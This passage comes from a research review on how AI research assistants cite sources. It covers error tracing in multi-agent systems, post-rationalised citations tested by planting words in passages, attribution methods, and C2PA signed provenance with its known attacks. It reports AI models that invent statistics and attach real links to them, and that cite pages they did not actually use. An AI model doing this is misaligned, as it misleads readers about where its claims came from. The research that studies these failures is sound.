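- *Insufficient citations:* the sentence combines the company's notice with a laboratory report but links only to the notice.

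To test a sentence, a judge (GPT-5 mini) first copies every passage in the model's input that supports it. If these passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge removes the passages without links and checks whether the rest are still enough. If they are, but the sentence has no links of its own, the error is an uncited output. If the sentence does have links, the judge keeps only the passages whose links appear in it, and if those don't fully support it, the error is insufficient citations.

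Tracing starts from a faulty sentence in the final report and repeats this test backwards. If the orchestrator introduced the error, the search stops. If the orchestrator passed on its input correctly, the program moves to the model that wrote the supporting passage, and continues until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's error rate | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
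| Reporter's (drafts the chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Researcher's | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher's, in summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher's, in copied excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Models did best when they handled one page at a time. AI-Q's search summaries merge several pages, and 62% of their sentences had an error. The other two systems summarise each page separately and had far lower error rates.

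AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for 84.7% of the traced errors, even though the researcher has a much higher error rate. This is partly because some bad notes never reach the report, and partly because of the tracing method. It works backwards and stops at the first error, so when both the researcher and the orchestrator mishandled a sentence, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The figure is therefore the share of errors that a perfect researcher would not have prevented, and fixing the orchestrator would expose some of the researcher's mistakes.

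Multiplying the success rates of AI-Q's searcher summaries (0.38), researcher (0.292) and orchestrator (0.691) gives about 8%, but the report's actual recall was 58.7%. The orchestrator probably skips many weak notes, and it also receives the excerpts, which are nearly always sound.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations. The rest were citation errors, in which the system had read a source that supported the claim but cited it incompletely or not at all. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often cited a real page for a precise statistic it had invented. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two systems use stronger models as orchestrators. That may well explain the hallucinations, although nobody has tested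 the same system with different models.

An invented claim can pass unchanged through every later stage. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into shared databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator copied the claim and links into the report. Neither model misreported its input, so the error could be found only by checking the original pages.

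Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q, each on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original excerpts, and the other added one instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to just under 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are three to four percentage points, so the gains in recall could be partly due to chance.

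After the instruction, the orchestrator's share of errors fell to 77% and the researcher's rose from 15% to 23%, as one would expect if errors further back were coming into view. (The judge's verdicts matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences in all these figures mean little.)

### Reading more of each page

Chaganti varied how much of each source the model received. Qwen3-4B, a small model that runs on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics from the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each paper its search found. The share of cited claims that were supported rose from 0.45 at 400 characters to 0.55 at 800 and 0.58 at 1,500. The second judge also found a clear rise, from 0.44 to 0.61.

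Repairing a brief afterwards worked less well than reading more at the start. Deleting or rewriting weak claims raised support from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69, but the briefs then cited fewer of the relevant papers. Reading more at the start didn't reduce the number of relevant papers cited.

This fits with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found, because reading more pages is different from reading more of each page. A model with room for 12,000 characters could read the first 400 characters of each of 30 pages, or the first 1,500 of each of eight. The results, together with the low error rates for single-page summaries, favour reading eight pages. However, no experiment has compared the two directly, and the gain may not carry over to large models, which can read many whole pages at once.

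### Newer models

Models released since the summer of 2026 are very good at attaching genuine quotations to their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. When only the citations placed closest to the claim were counted, GPT-4.1-mini attached a genuine quotation to 34% of its claims, Claude Opus 5 to 98%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash to all of them. A genuine quotation may not support the claim, but the reader can judge that in seconds.

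Language models still overstate what a source establishes. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen, so the right answer was no. In 43 cases, the models said an earlier paper answered or nearly answered a question, and they were wrong in 34 of them. This isn't a general error rate, because Zyskind chose questions on which such claims were likely to be false.

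When asked to check the cited paper separately, the same models rejected 31 of those 34 overstated claims, which they had made while writing answers. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

Zyskind used this to improve answers with a fixed template, which gives the model's separate verdict first and then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper. GPT-6 Astra had judged 98% of the questions to be open but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. With the template, it did so in 95%. Only telling models to begin with their verdict helped much less, because they then described the earlier papers as if most of the work was already done.

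## Whether the cited page is where the answer came from

A page can fully support a claim without having contributed to it. Language models learn many facts in training, so an assistant may have an answer before it searches. If it then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation passes every check of whether the page supports the claim, even though the answer would have been the same without the page.

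Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the claim, and the page had a causal influence on the claim. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", put to a model that learned the answer in training. The model answers "Berlin" every time, but there are four possible kinds of citation:

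- *Faithful:* the model takes the answer from a page that names Berlin as the capital, and cites that page.
- *Related:* the model cites a page it used, but all that page contains on the subject is that Bonn is no longer the capital.
- *Correct but unfaithful:* the model answers from memory, then cites the page that names Berlin because it matches.
- *Incorrect:* no retrieved page names Berlin, and the model cites one of them anyway.

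The faithful and the correct but unfaithful citation look identical on the screen. Reading the answer and the page cannot separate them, so researchers have to alter the pages and see what changes. (The word "faithful" also causes confusion. Many papers use it for support, and Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard*, judge citations by whether a human author would have chosen them.)

### Planting words in the wrong page

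Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. They used 1,444 real questions that Wikipedia can answer, and gave the model five short Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered with citations. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2.
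2. The team copied the cited words, usually about four tokens, to the end of a different passage. In this case it was an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now ended with the name "Carl Weathers".
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among the others.
4. If the new answer repeated the statement and cited the altered passage for it, the team counted this as post-rationalisation. The model now cited passages 1, 2 and the Nixon article.

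| Where the team planted the words | Cases | Statement repeated | Altered passage cited | Share of repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's often-repeated "up to 57%" comes from the middle row, the worst of three conditions, where the model cited 273 of 476 doctored passages. The team had already excluded answers that no longer contained the statement; as a share of all 702 cases, the figure is 39%. It does not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract reads that way and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a figure for current systems in general.

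The wrong citation in the Nixon case is also weak evidence about the others. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement on average, and its citations of passages 1 and 2 may have been faithful. The experiment establishes, for one model from 2024 and one set of questions, that a few matching words can be enough to lead the model to cite a passage.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to displace another one. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

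The citation moved in this way for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, but for only 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. These figures could be lower than 57% because of the model, the one-citation rule or the counting method, since Khan and Bhuyan included the answers that Wallat and colleagues excluded.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model was arguably following instructions when it cited the cartoon passage, because the prompt restricted it to answering from the passages and that one now contained the words. They have not checked by hand how often this alternative reading of their result fits.

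Evidence from inside a model suggests that shallow matching plays a part in citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a question about Uganda's capital, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer mattered less. In this model, the decision to cite seems to depend heavily on whether the document and the question contain the same name, and can run in parallel with producing the answer. The documents were single sentences, so citing longer pages may involve more than matching names.

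### Removing or changing the page

The general test of a citation is to take the page away, run the model again and see whether the claim survives. *The Deterministic Horizon* writes the effect of page d on claim c as

$$P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

An assistant might have a 0.95 probability of telling a resident that the water is safe when the assistant has the company's notice, and a 0.15 probability when it doesn't. The effect of the notice is the difference, 0.80. If the probability is 0.95 in both cases, the notice has no effect.

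A single rerun is not enough, because a model's output varies even when nothing changes. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports 120 cases in which researchers generated an answer a second time under the same conditions. In 15% of them, the model switched between citing and not citing a given page.

The test also fails when several pages contain the same information. Suppose the notice and a newspaper report both announce the all-clear, and the claim has probability 0.95 with either page or both, and 0.10 with neither. Removing one page at a time gives each an effect of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.85.

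*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) therefore measures whether a passage is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. In the water example, each page is sufficient and neither is necessary. A tester could also remove both pages together, which would show that the answer depended on the pages but not which one the model used.

Removing the page about Berlin doesn't change the answer, even if the model took the answer from that page, because the answer is also in the model's memory, which a tester cannot remove. It helps to change the page instead, so that it conflicts with the memory.

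In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced dates and other numbers with false values in all the retrieved passages, then asked the models again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the original had used its memory. When the passages were altered to read 1967, one model dated the first iPhone's release to June 29, 1967, which is false but matches the altered passages. When the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* were altered to read 1952, the same model still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages that no longer contained it.

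Abbas and colleagues tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. This share tended to rise with size within one family of models. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the remembered claims carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. The study did not include the far larger models behind today's main assistants, so these rates may not apply to those models.

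The result depends on how the researchers alter the pages. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rate they measured. The size of the change also matters. For the largest model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smaller change gives the fairer figure. In about a quarter of its cases, this model gave the planted date but objected to it, a response the test had not allowed for. For example, it reported that *Jersey Shore* ended in 2029 and added that the dates "seem unusually high".

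Checks of whether the cited page supports a claim did no better than chance at finding claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a page that agrees with what it remembers. This explains the result well for ordinary pages, but not for the pages they had altered to remove the remembered value. A careful reader would have seen 1952 on the page and 1977 in the answer, so the failure must be partly due to the small checking programs.

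### Ways of building a citation

The way an assistant produces its links limits how faithful they can be. Many models write the links along with the answer, as Command R+ did. These citations may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. A typical prompt, printed in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), requires a citation immediately after every sentence, even if the model drew that sentence from its training data.

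Other systems write the answer first and then search for pages to support it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design. The search may find a page the model had read, but only by coincidence.

In a third approach, the model first picks the few passages that bear on the question, then writes from those alone. The links then cover every passage the model was given when writing, though it can still fill gaps from memory. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes both this approach and after-the-fact citation by a language model as slow, because they need several model calls.

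When an assistant quotes a page word for word, software can check the quotation by searching the page for it. Some interfaces prevent misquotation by numbering every sentence in the retrieved text, having the model output only the numbers, and displaying the matching sentences. Both methods show the reader exactly where to look, but not whether the model chose the passage before or after arriving at the claim.

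*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares adding citations while generating the answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. It measures coverage, which is the share of the known correct citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines citation precision and recall.

| Question set | Attached afterwards: coverage | correctness | Written with the answer: coverage | correctness |
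|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 75% | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 78% | 12% | 65% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 99% | 26% | 97% | 27% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 74% | 75% | 27% | 94% |

The paper describes a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but only the FEVER results show a clear one. On ALCE, attaching citations after the answer was written scored higher on both measures. The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, which seem to equate coverage with recall. A recall of 27% would cap correctness at 43%, not the reported 94%, so the two must have been calculated differently. The most advanced after-the-fact method also searched repeatedly and verified its citations, so timing was not the only difference.

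Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses. Where precision matters most, as in strict claim checking, they recommend writing the citations with the answer. None of their measures covers causal faithfulness, so their recommendation does not account for it, and Wallat and colleagues consider adding citations afterwards unfaithful by design.

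### Tracing an answer by removing parts of the text

Software can also work out a model's sources without asking the model to name them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences that led a model to make a statement, which may differ from the sentences that support it. If an assistant reads that the water is safe in the northern districts and writes that it is safe everywhere, a search for supporting sentences finds nothing, but ContextCite should find the sentence the assistant misread.

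The program deletes a random selection of sentences from the retrieved text and records the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. After repeating this many times, it fits a simple model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here v is 1 for a sentence that stays and 0 for one the program deleted, and each weight w is that sentence's score. If b is −3 and two sentences each have a weight of 2.5, the statement has a probability of 88% when both stay, 38% when one stays and 5% when neither does. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero and needs few trials. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

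Random deletion handles duplicates better than removing one page at a time. Suppose the left side of the equation is 2 when at least one of two identical sentences remains and −3 when both are gone. Deleting only one has no effect. But random deletion removes both in a quarter of trials, so a plain fit gives each a weight of 2.5. With five copies, all five are deleted in only one trial in 32, and each weight falls to about 0.3.

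The method is less reliable when the model has already learned a passage's content. Trinh and colleagues trained models on part of a collection of documents and compared the passages' scores before and after. For ContextCite and three similar methods, the two rankings of the passages with Llama 3 8B overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model had already learned its content. Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance at separating remembered claims from retrieved ones.

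It also takes a lot of computation. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports 64 runs of the model for each statement traced, and in one set of agent conversations there were typically more sentences to score than runs. *TracLLM* (2025) is one of several successors designed for longer texts.

### Training models to cite what they used

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to produce faithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting test on three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None showed a detectable improvement in citation faithfulness over the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The test would probably have detected a 7-point improvement, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

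Rewarding a model for citing pages that support its claims does not necessarily make it cite the pages it used. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a deep research agent with a reward for citations that lead to a stored snippet and support the claim. A post-rationalised citation, which the model finds to back up an answer it already had, can receive the full reward.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built the removal test into the reward. For a statement r, a retrieved text C and a set of cited sentences E, it is

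$$\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

The reward is high when the cited sentences alone are enough to produce the answer and the rest of the text is not. In the example of the two reports on the water, citing only the notice earns log(0.95/0.95), or 0, while citing both earns log(0.95/0.10), or about 2.3. So the reward encourages a model to cite every page that contains the fact.

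With this reward, a small model's combined score for citation precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 79.1. The score measures support, so the experiment shows that a causal signal can improve support, but it doesn't show how much more faithful the citations became. Khan and Bhuyan propose more directly penalizing a model whenever its citation follows planted words. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a trainer would need to vary the position. Otherwise, the model might learn only to ignore last sentences.

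*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example of the behaviour such training should produce. After the researchers deleted the passage stating a museum founder's birthplace, their agent still identified the founder but reported that the evidence did not include her birthplace.

### Whether readers need the causal history

Readers want to know whether a claim is true, so perhaps it doesn't matter to them how a program arrived at it. Buchmann and Gurevych hold that a model should cite a relevant page even when it already has the fact from training, because citations are meant to let people verify answers. A doctor who remembers the right dose and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong. Wallat and colleagues would prefer the assistant to leave out the link or to name "model memory" as the source. Omitting the link would be more honest about where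 the claim came from but give the reader nothing to check.

Whether the assistant used the cited page matters because many readers never open it and judge the answer by the standing of the source. If the answer links to a water company's page, they assume that the assistant got its answer from the company and would have answered differently if the company had reported something else. If the assistant did not use the page, the company's name leads these readers to trust the answer more than they should.

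One could object that the company's page does support the claim, so the authority is real. But a page that an assistant picked because it agreed is weaker evidence than one it read before it had an answer. Suppose an assistant leans towards an answer to a yes-or-no question and looks through ten independent pages, each right with probability 0.9, for one that agrees. If its answer is right, it will almost certainly find one. If its answer is wrong, it will still find one with probability

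$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The link therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. If the assistant had read one page and repeated what was there, the link would have multiplied them by 9. Starting from even odds, the answer has a 61% chance of being right in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. A reader who opens the page can't tell which case applies, because the page supports the claim in both. The problem is small for questions on which nearly all pages agree, such as the capital of Germany, and large for questions on which they conflict.

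An assistant could label each link to show whether the answer came from that page or the page merely agrees with it. Current methods are not accurate enough to assign those labels after the answer is written. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting, without altering the pages, which claims came from the model's memory. Their own detector, one of the two best, compares how certain the model is of a value with and without the pages. At most 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. The detector identifies values the model could produce from memory, even if the model took them from the pages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give 220 values without any pages, but when the passages were altered, it followed them on 191 of those values.

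## Signed provenance: proving who published something

A citation helps a reader only if the cited page comes from the publisher named on it. When an assistant fetches a notice from a water company's website, the encrypted connection confirms the site's address. But assistants also read copies, such as a news agency's story on another outlet's site or a notice pasted into a forum. Anyone could have altered a copy or forged one under the publisher's name. A digital signature lets a program check the copy without trusting the site that hosts it.

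### How a digital signature works

The signer's software first computes a hash, a number that depends on every character of the text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for text of any length. Removing the word "northern" from a boil-water notice produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the text.

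The software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer has. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The RSA method shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the company's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the notice's hash is 4. The company computes

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 16. A reader's program raises it to the power 3 and gets

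$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

which matches the hash of the notice. If a forger deletes "northern" and the hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, and the program reports a mismatch. To sign the altered notice, the forger would need the 7. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work that out, so real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits.

So far, the check shows only that the text came from whoever holds a certain private key. To connect that key to a name, a certificate authority, which is a company that checks identities, signs a file called a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a particular organisation. A second authority may have certified the first, and so on, until the chain reaches a certificate that the reader's program already lists as trusted. If a thief copies the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects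 only programs that check for revocation.

### What C2PA adds

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has built a standard for signing media on these methods. Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee, and the coalition has over 400 other members, according to an FAQ from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media. The public name for the signed information is Content Credentials. The aim is to help people understand where a digital file came from, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

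The information sits in a block called a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool made it, what edits followed and whether AI was used. One assertion holds the hash of the content, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The manifest also contains a claim, which lists the hashes of the assertions, and a signature on that claim. This single signature protects every assertion, because changing an assertion would change its hash, which would no longer match the one listed in the claim.

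A manifest inside a file can't include a hash of the whole file, because adding the hash would change the file. The signing software therefore marks a stretch of the file, the exclusion range, that the hash does not cover. A program that verifies the file works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the manifest and checks the signature on the claim.
2. It follows the signer's chain of certificates to one on its trust list.
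3. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim.
4. It recomputes the hash of the content outside the exclusion range and compares it with the hard binding.

If the fourth step fails, the content has changed since signing. The failure doesn't show whether a forger or an image-resizing tool changed it.

Since version 2.0 of the standard, the main signature has identified only the camera or software that produced the file. The publisher adds a second signature in an "identity assertion", designed by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. At IPTC's summit in Toronto in April 2026, Tim Murphy of the company Pixelstream compared the main signature to the nutrition label on a soup can and the identity assertion to the brand on the front. An assistant checking whether a notice came from the water company needs the identity assertion.

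C2PA has also become stricter about which tools it trusts. According to Kaptur (2026), a publication about visual technology, getting onto an earlier trust list took little more than emailing a certificate. Now only tools that pass C2PA's conformance programme can produce trusted signatures.

### Signing text

Most early uses of C2PA involved photographs, whose files have room for metadata. Plain text files don't, and C2PA's implementation guidance suggested keeping the manifest for such formats in a separate repository. Version 2.3 of the standard extended manifests to plain text. Encypher, which sells signing services and says it wrote the text part of the standard, publishes a free software library with three methods that the company attributes to version 2.4.

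The method for plain text hides the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. The software appends the manifest to the end of the text as a string of selectors. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes in the usual encoding, far more than the text of a short notice.

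These characters survive copying and pasting, but someone who copies only the middle paragraph will miss them. Someone who copies only the last paragraph will get the manifest, but its hash will no longer match the text. An assistant should remove the characters before passing the text to its language model, since they take up space and contain no information about the water.

The second method is for structured text, such as program code or files with a header. It puts the manifest, or a link to it, in a visible block between two marker lines, inside a comment that other programs ignore. The third method is for web pages. It puts the manifest in a script element in the page's head, or links to it from there. The link is the preferred option in Encypher's library.

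In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (2026), a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley object to the invisible-character scheme as it appears in version 2.3. They write that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. One practical risk is that software that follows the rules may delete the selectors as stray characters, which would also remove the signature.

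Web pages pose a different difficulty because a news site may show each visitor different advertisements on the same page. The hash covers everything outside the exclusion range, so the site would have to sign every version separately or give programs a clean copy of the article to check.

### Who counts as a news publisher

A certificate can prove that a page came from a registered company called Riverside News, but not whether that company is a newsroom or a shell company. IPTC addresses this with its Verified News Publishers List, which records the certificates of organisations that IPTC has confirmed as news publishers.

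IPTC checks the publisher, and a certificate authority then issues the certificate. IPTC's rules require the authority to confirm that the publisher is legally registered and that the applicant acts on its behalf. IPTC's approval lasts one year (IPTC, 2024). If somebody else uses the publisher's key, IPTC can have the certificate revoked, usually after giving the publisher up to 30 days to fix the problem.

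The list began in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR. IPTC later added Deutsche Welle and the news agency Agence France-Presse, and the list now also includes France Télévisions. It has at least six members, all public broadcasters except Agence France-Presse, while NewsGuard has rated thousands of websites.

IPTC doesn't judge the quality or truth of what these publishers produce, so a place on the list can't replace a source rating, but it can make a rating safer to use. An assistant usually looks up a rating by web address, which fails when the article appears somewhere else. If the publisher signed the article, the assistant could apply the publisher's rating wherever the article was copied, and would not apply it to an impostor with a similar name.

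### A signed notice in an assistant's hands

Suppose the water company signs its notice that the northern districts are safe, and an assistant finds a copy on a neighbourhood website. Retrieval programs often reduce a page to its main text, which would remove a manifest in the page's head. The assistant would have to check the signature on the original file before extracting the text.

If the signature is valid and the signer's name is the company's, the assistant can treat the notice as the company's own, even though the neighbourhood site has a low rating or none. The assistant has to check the name because an altered notice can carry a valid signature from somebody else. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an attacker can strip a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions.

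When a signature check fails, the cause may well be a faulty publishing system, because a forger who knows about signatures can remove the manifest altogether. The assistant's best response is to fetch the company's own page and compare the two texts.

The assistant would then keep the signed file with the passage it used while it writes. Its answer could show the company's name, the date and the exact sentence from the notice separately from the assistant's summary, so a reader would see which words the company had signed and which the assistant had written.

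IPTC's July 2026 account of public C2PA implementations lists no major assistant that checks signatures on the news articles it retrieves. It does include several companies that make assistants. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put Content Credentials in media that their AI tools generate. LinkedIn shows them on images and videos, and TikTok reads them in uploaded files so that it can label AI-generated content. IPTC does not present its account as complete, so an assistant could check article signatures without being listed. But assistants would find few signatures to check. The news organisation in the account that signs its daily output, France Télévisions, signs video of its news broadcasts, not articles.

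### What a valid signature leaves open

A company can sign a false notice as easily as a true one. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that trust in the content still depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so this warning comes from a supporter of signed provenance. In the water example, a mislabelled laboratory sample would produce a notice that is authentic and unaltered but wrong.

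A true notice can also go out of date. The company's original warning to boil all tap water still has a valid signature after the company replaces it. An assistant that found only the original could show it as verified and still give the resident the wrong advice. The assistant would have to compare dates and look for a newer notice, as it would without signatures.

Dates are one of the weak points of C2PA. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). A signature covers the content, and an optional timestamp from an independent authority covers the signature. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. An all-clear notice signed last year could then carry today's timestamp. A publisher can reduce this risk by writing the date in the notice itself, where the signature protects it.

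The team also found that the standard does not require programs to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Adam Horshack had used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid and another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither displayed the revocation.

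C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, in order to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask the certificate authority, and that request can reveal whose content somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting programs download whole lists of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less.

Some signatures stop working over time. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed the signature check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. This would be a problem for an assistant that relies on archives.

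IPTC answers that recent versions of C2PA have fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That doesn't meet the objection, because an attacker can still swap a file's timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism yet. Their attacks exploit how C2PA combines its parts, not the underlying mathematics, so an assistant's developer could avoid some of them by always checking whether certificates have been revoked and by taking dates only from signed text.

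### Summaries, missing signatures and lost metadata

Even a perfect summary has different words from the original notice, so it has a different hash and the publisher's signature doesn't apply to it. The signature protects the notice only until the assistant starts writing the summary, which is when it drops the word "northern".

Signing could still give quotations some protection. The hash in an ordinary manifest covers the whole text, so nobody can check a single sentence without the rest. A publisher could instead build a Merkle tree. It would hash each sentence, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, repeat until one hash remains, and sign that hash. An assistant could then prove that a quoted sentence came from a 64-sentence article by supplying six other hashes. But the assistant could still quote "may drink from the tap again" and leave out the next sentence, about the southern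 districts.

An article without a signature is hard to interpret. If forgers never sign in the real publisher's name, and a share g of genuine articles have signatures, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by

$$1 - g$$

Suppose 95% of the articles an assistant finds under a publisher's name are genuine. If the publisher signs 1% of its articles, an unsigned one is still 95% likely to be genuine. If it signs 90%, the probability falls to 66%. IPTC hopes that a missing signature will one day be a warning, but for most publishers that is a long way off. Young and colleagues worry that people will come to reject authentic material because it has no signature.

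Here g has to mean the share of articles whose signatures reach the reader intact. LinkedIn shows a Content Credentials icon on an image but strips the metadata from the copy it displays, so a user can't check that copy elsewhere. According to Kaptur, old newsroom software discards metadata when files arrive, a converted video no longer matches its hash, and delivery networks send files out without their manifests.

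C2PA provides for lost manifests with "soft bindings", which are invisible watermarks or fingerprints that a program can use to find the manifest in a database. They can survive cropping or a screenshot, but IPTC warns that they sometimes miss a match or report a false one. They are weaker for text because paraphrasing, which is most of what an assistant does, can remove a watermark.

### Privacy and small publishers

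A detailed manifest can endanger people. If it records where and when somebody filmed a protest, it may help the police find them. C2PA allows publishers to remove such details, but IPTC reports that many tools don't yet support this well. IPTC therefore recommends that newsrooms strip all existing metadata and add a new manifest with only the information they are willing to vouch for.

Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. A witness can still prove their identity to a newsroom, which then signs the material in its own name. This protects the witness, but the public signature proves only that the newsroom published the material. Readers have to trust the newsroom about the rest, as they always have with newspapers' confidential sources.

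Small publishers face costs and paperwork. IPTC estimates that the certificate for an identity assertion costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into a newsroom's systems. IPTC's application rules were simpler for its own members and those of the European Broadcasting Union. Other publishers, probably including most village papers, had to apply through a senior officer with proof of authority.

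Supporters can reply that the standard is free, that publishers needn't join C2PA, and that IPTC plans to offer a simple signing tool. IPTC's 2024 rules restricted applications to a phased roll-out, but it has since opened them through a short form. These steps lower the barrier but don't remove it. An assistant can avoid making matters worse by treating a valid signature as evidence of who published a page and, until signing is common, treating a missing one as no evidence either way.

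### Tracing a claim through many documents

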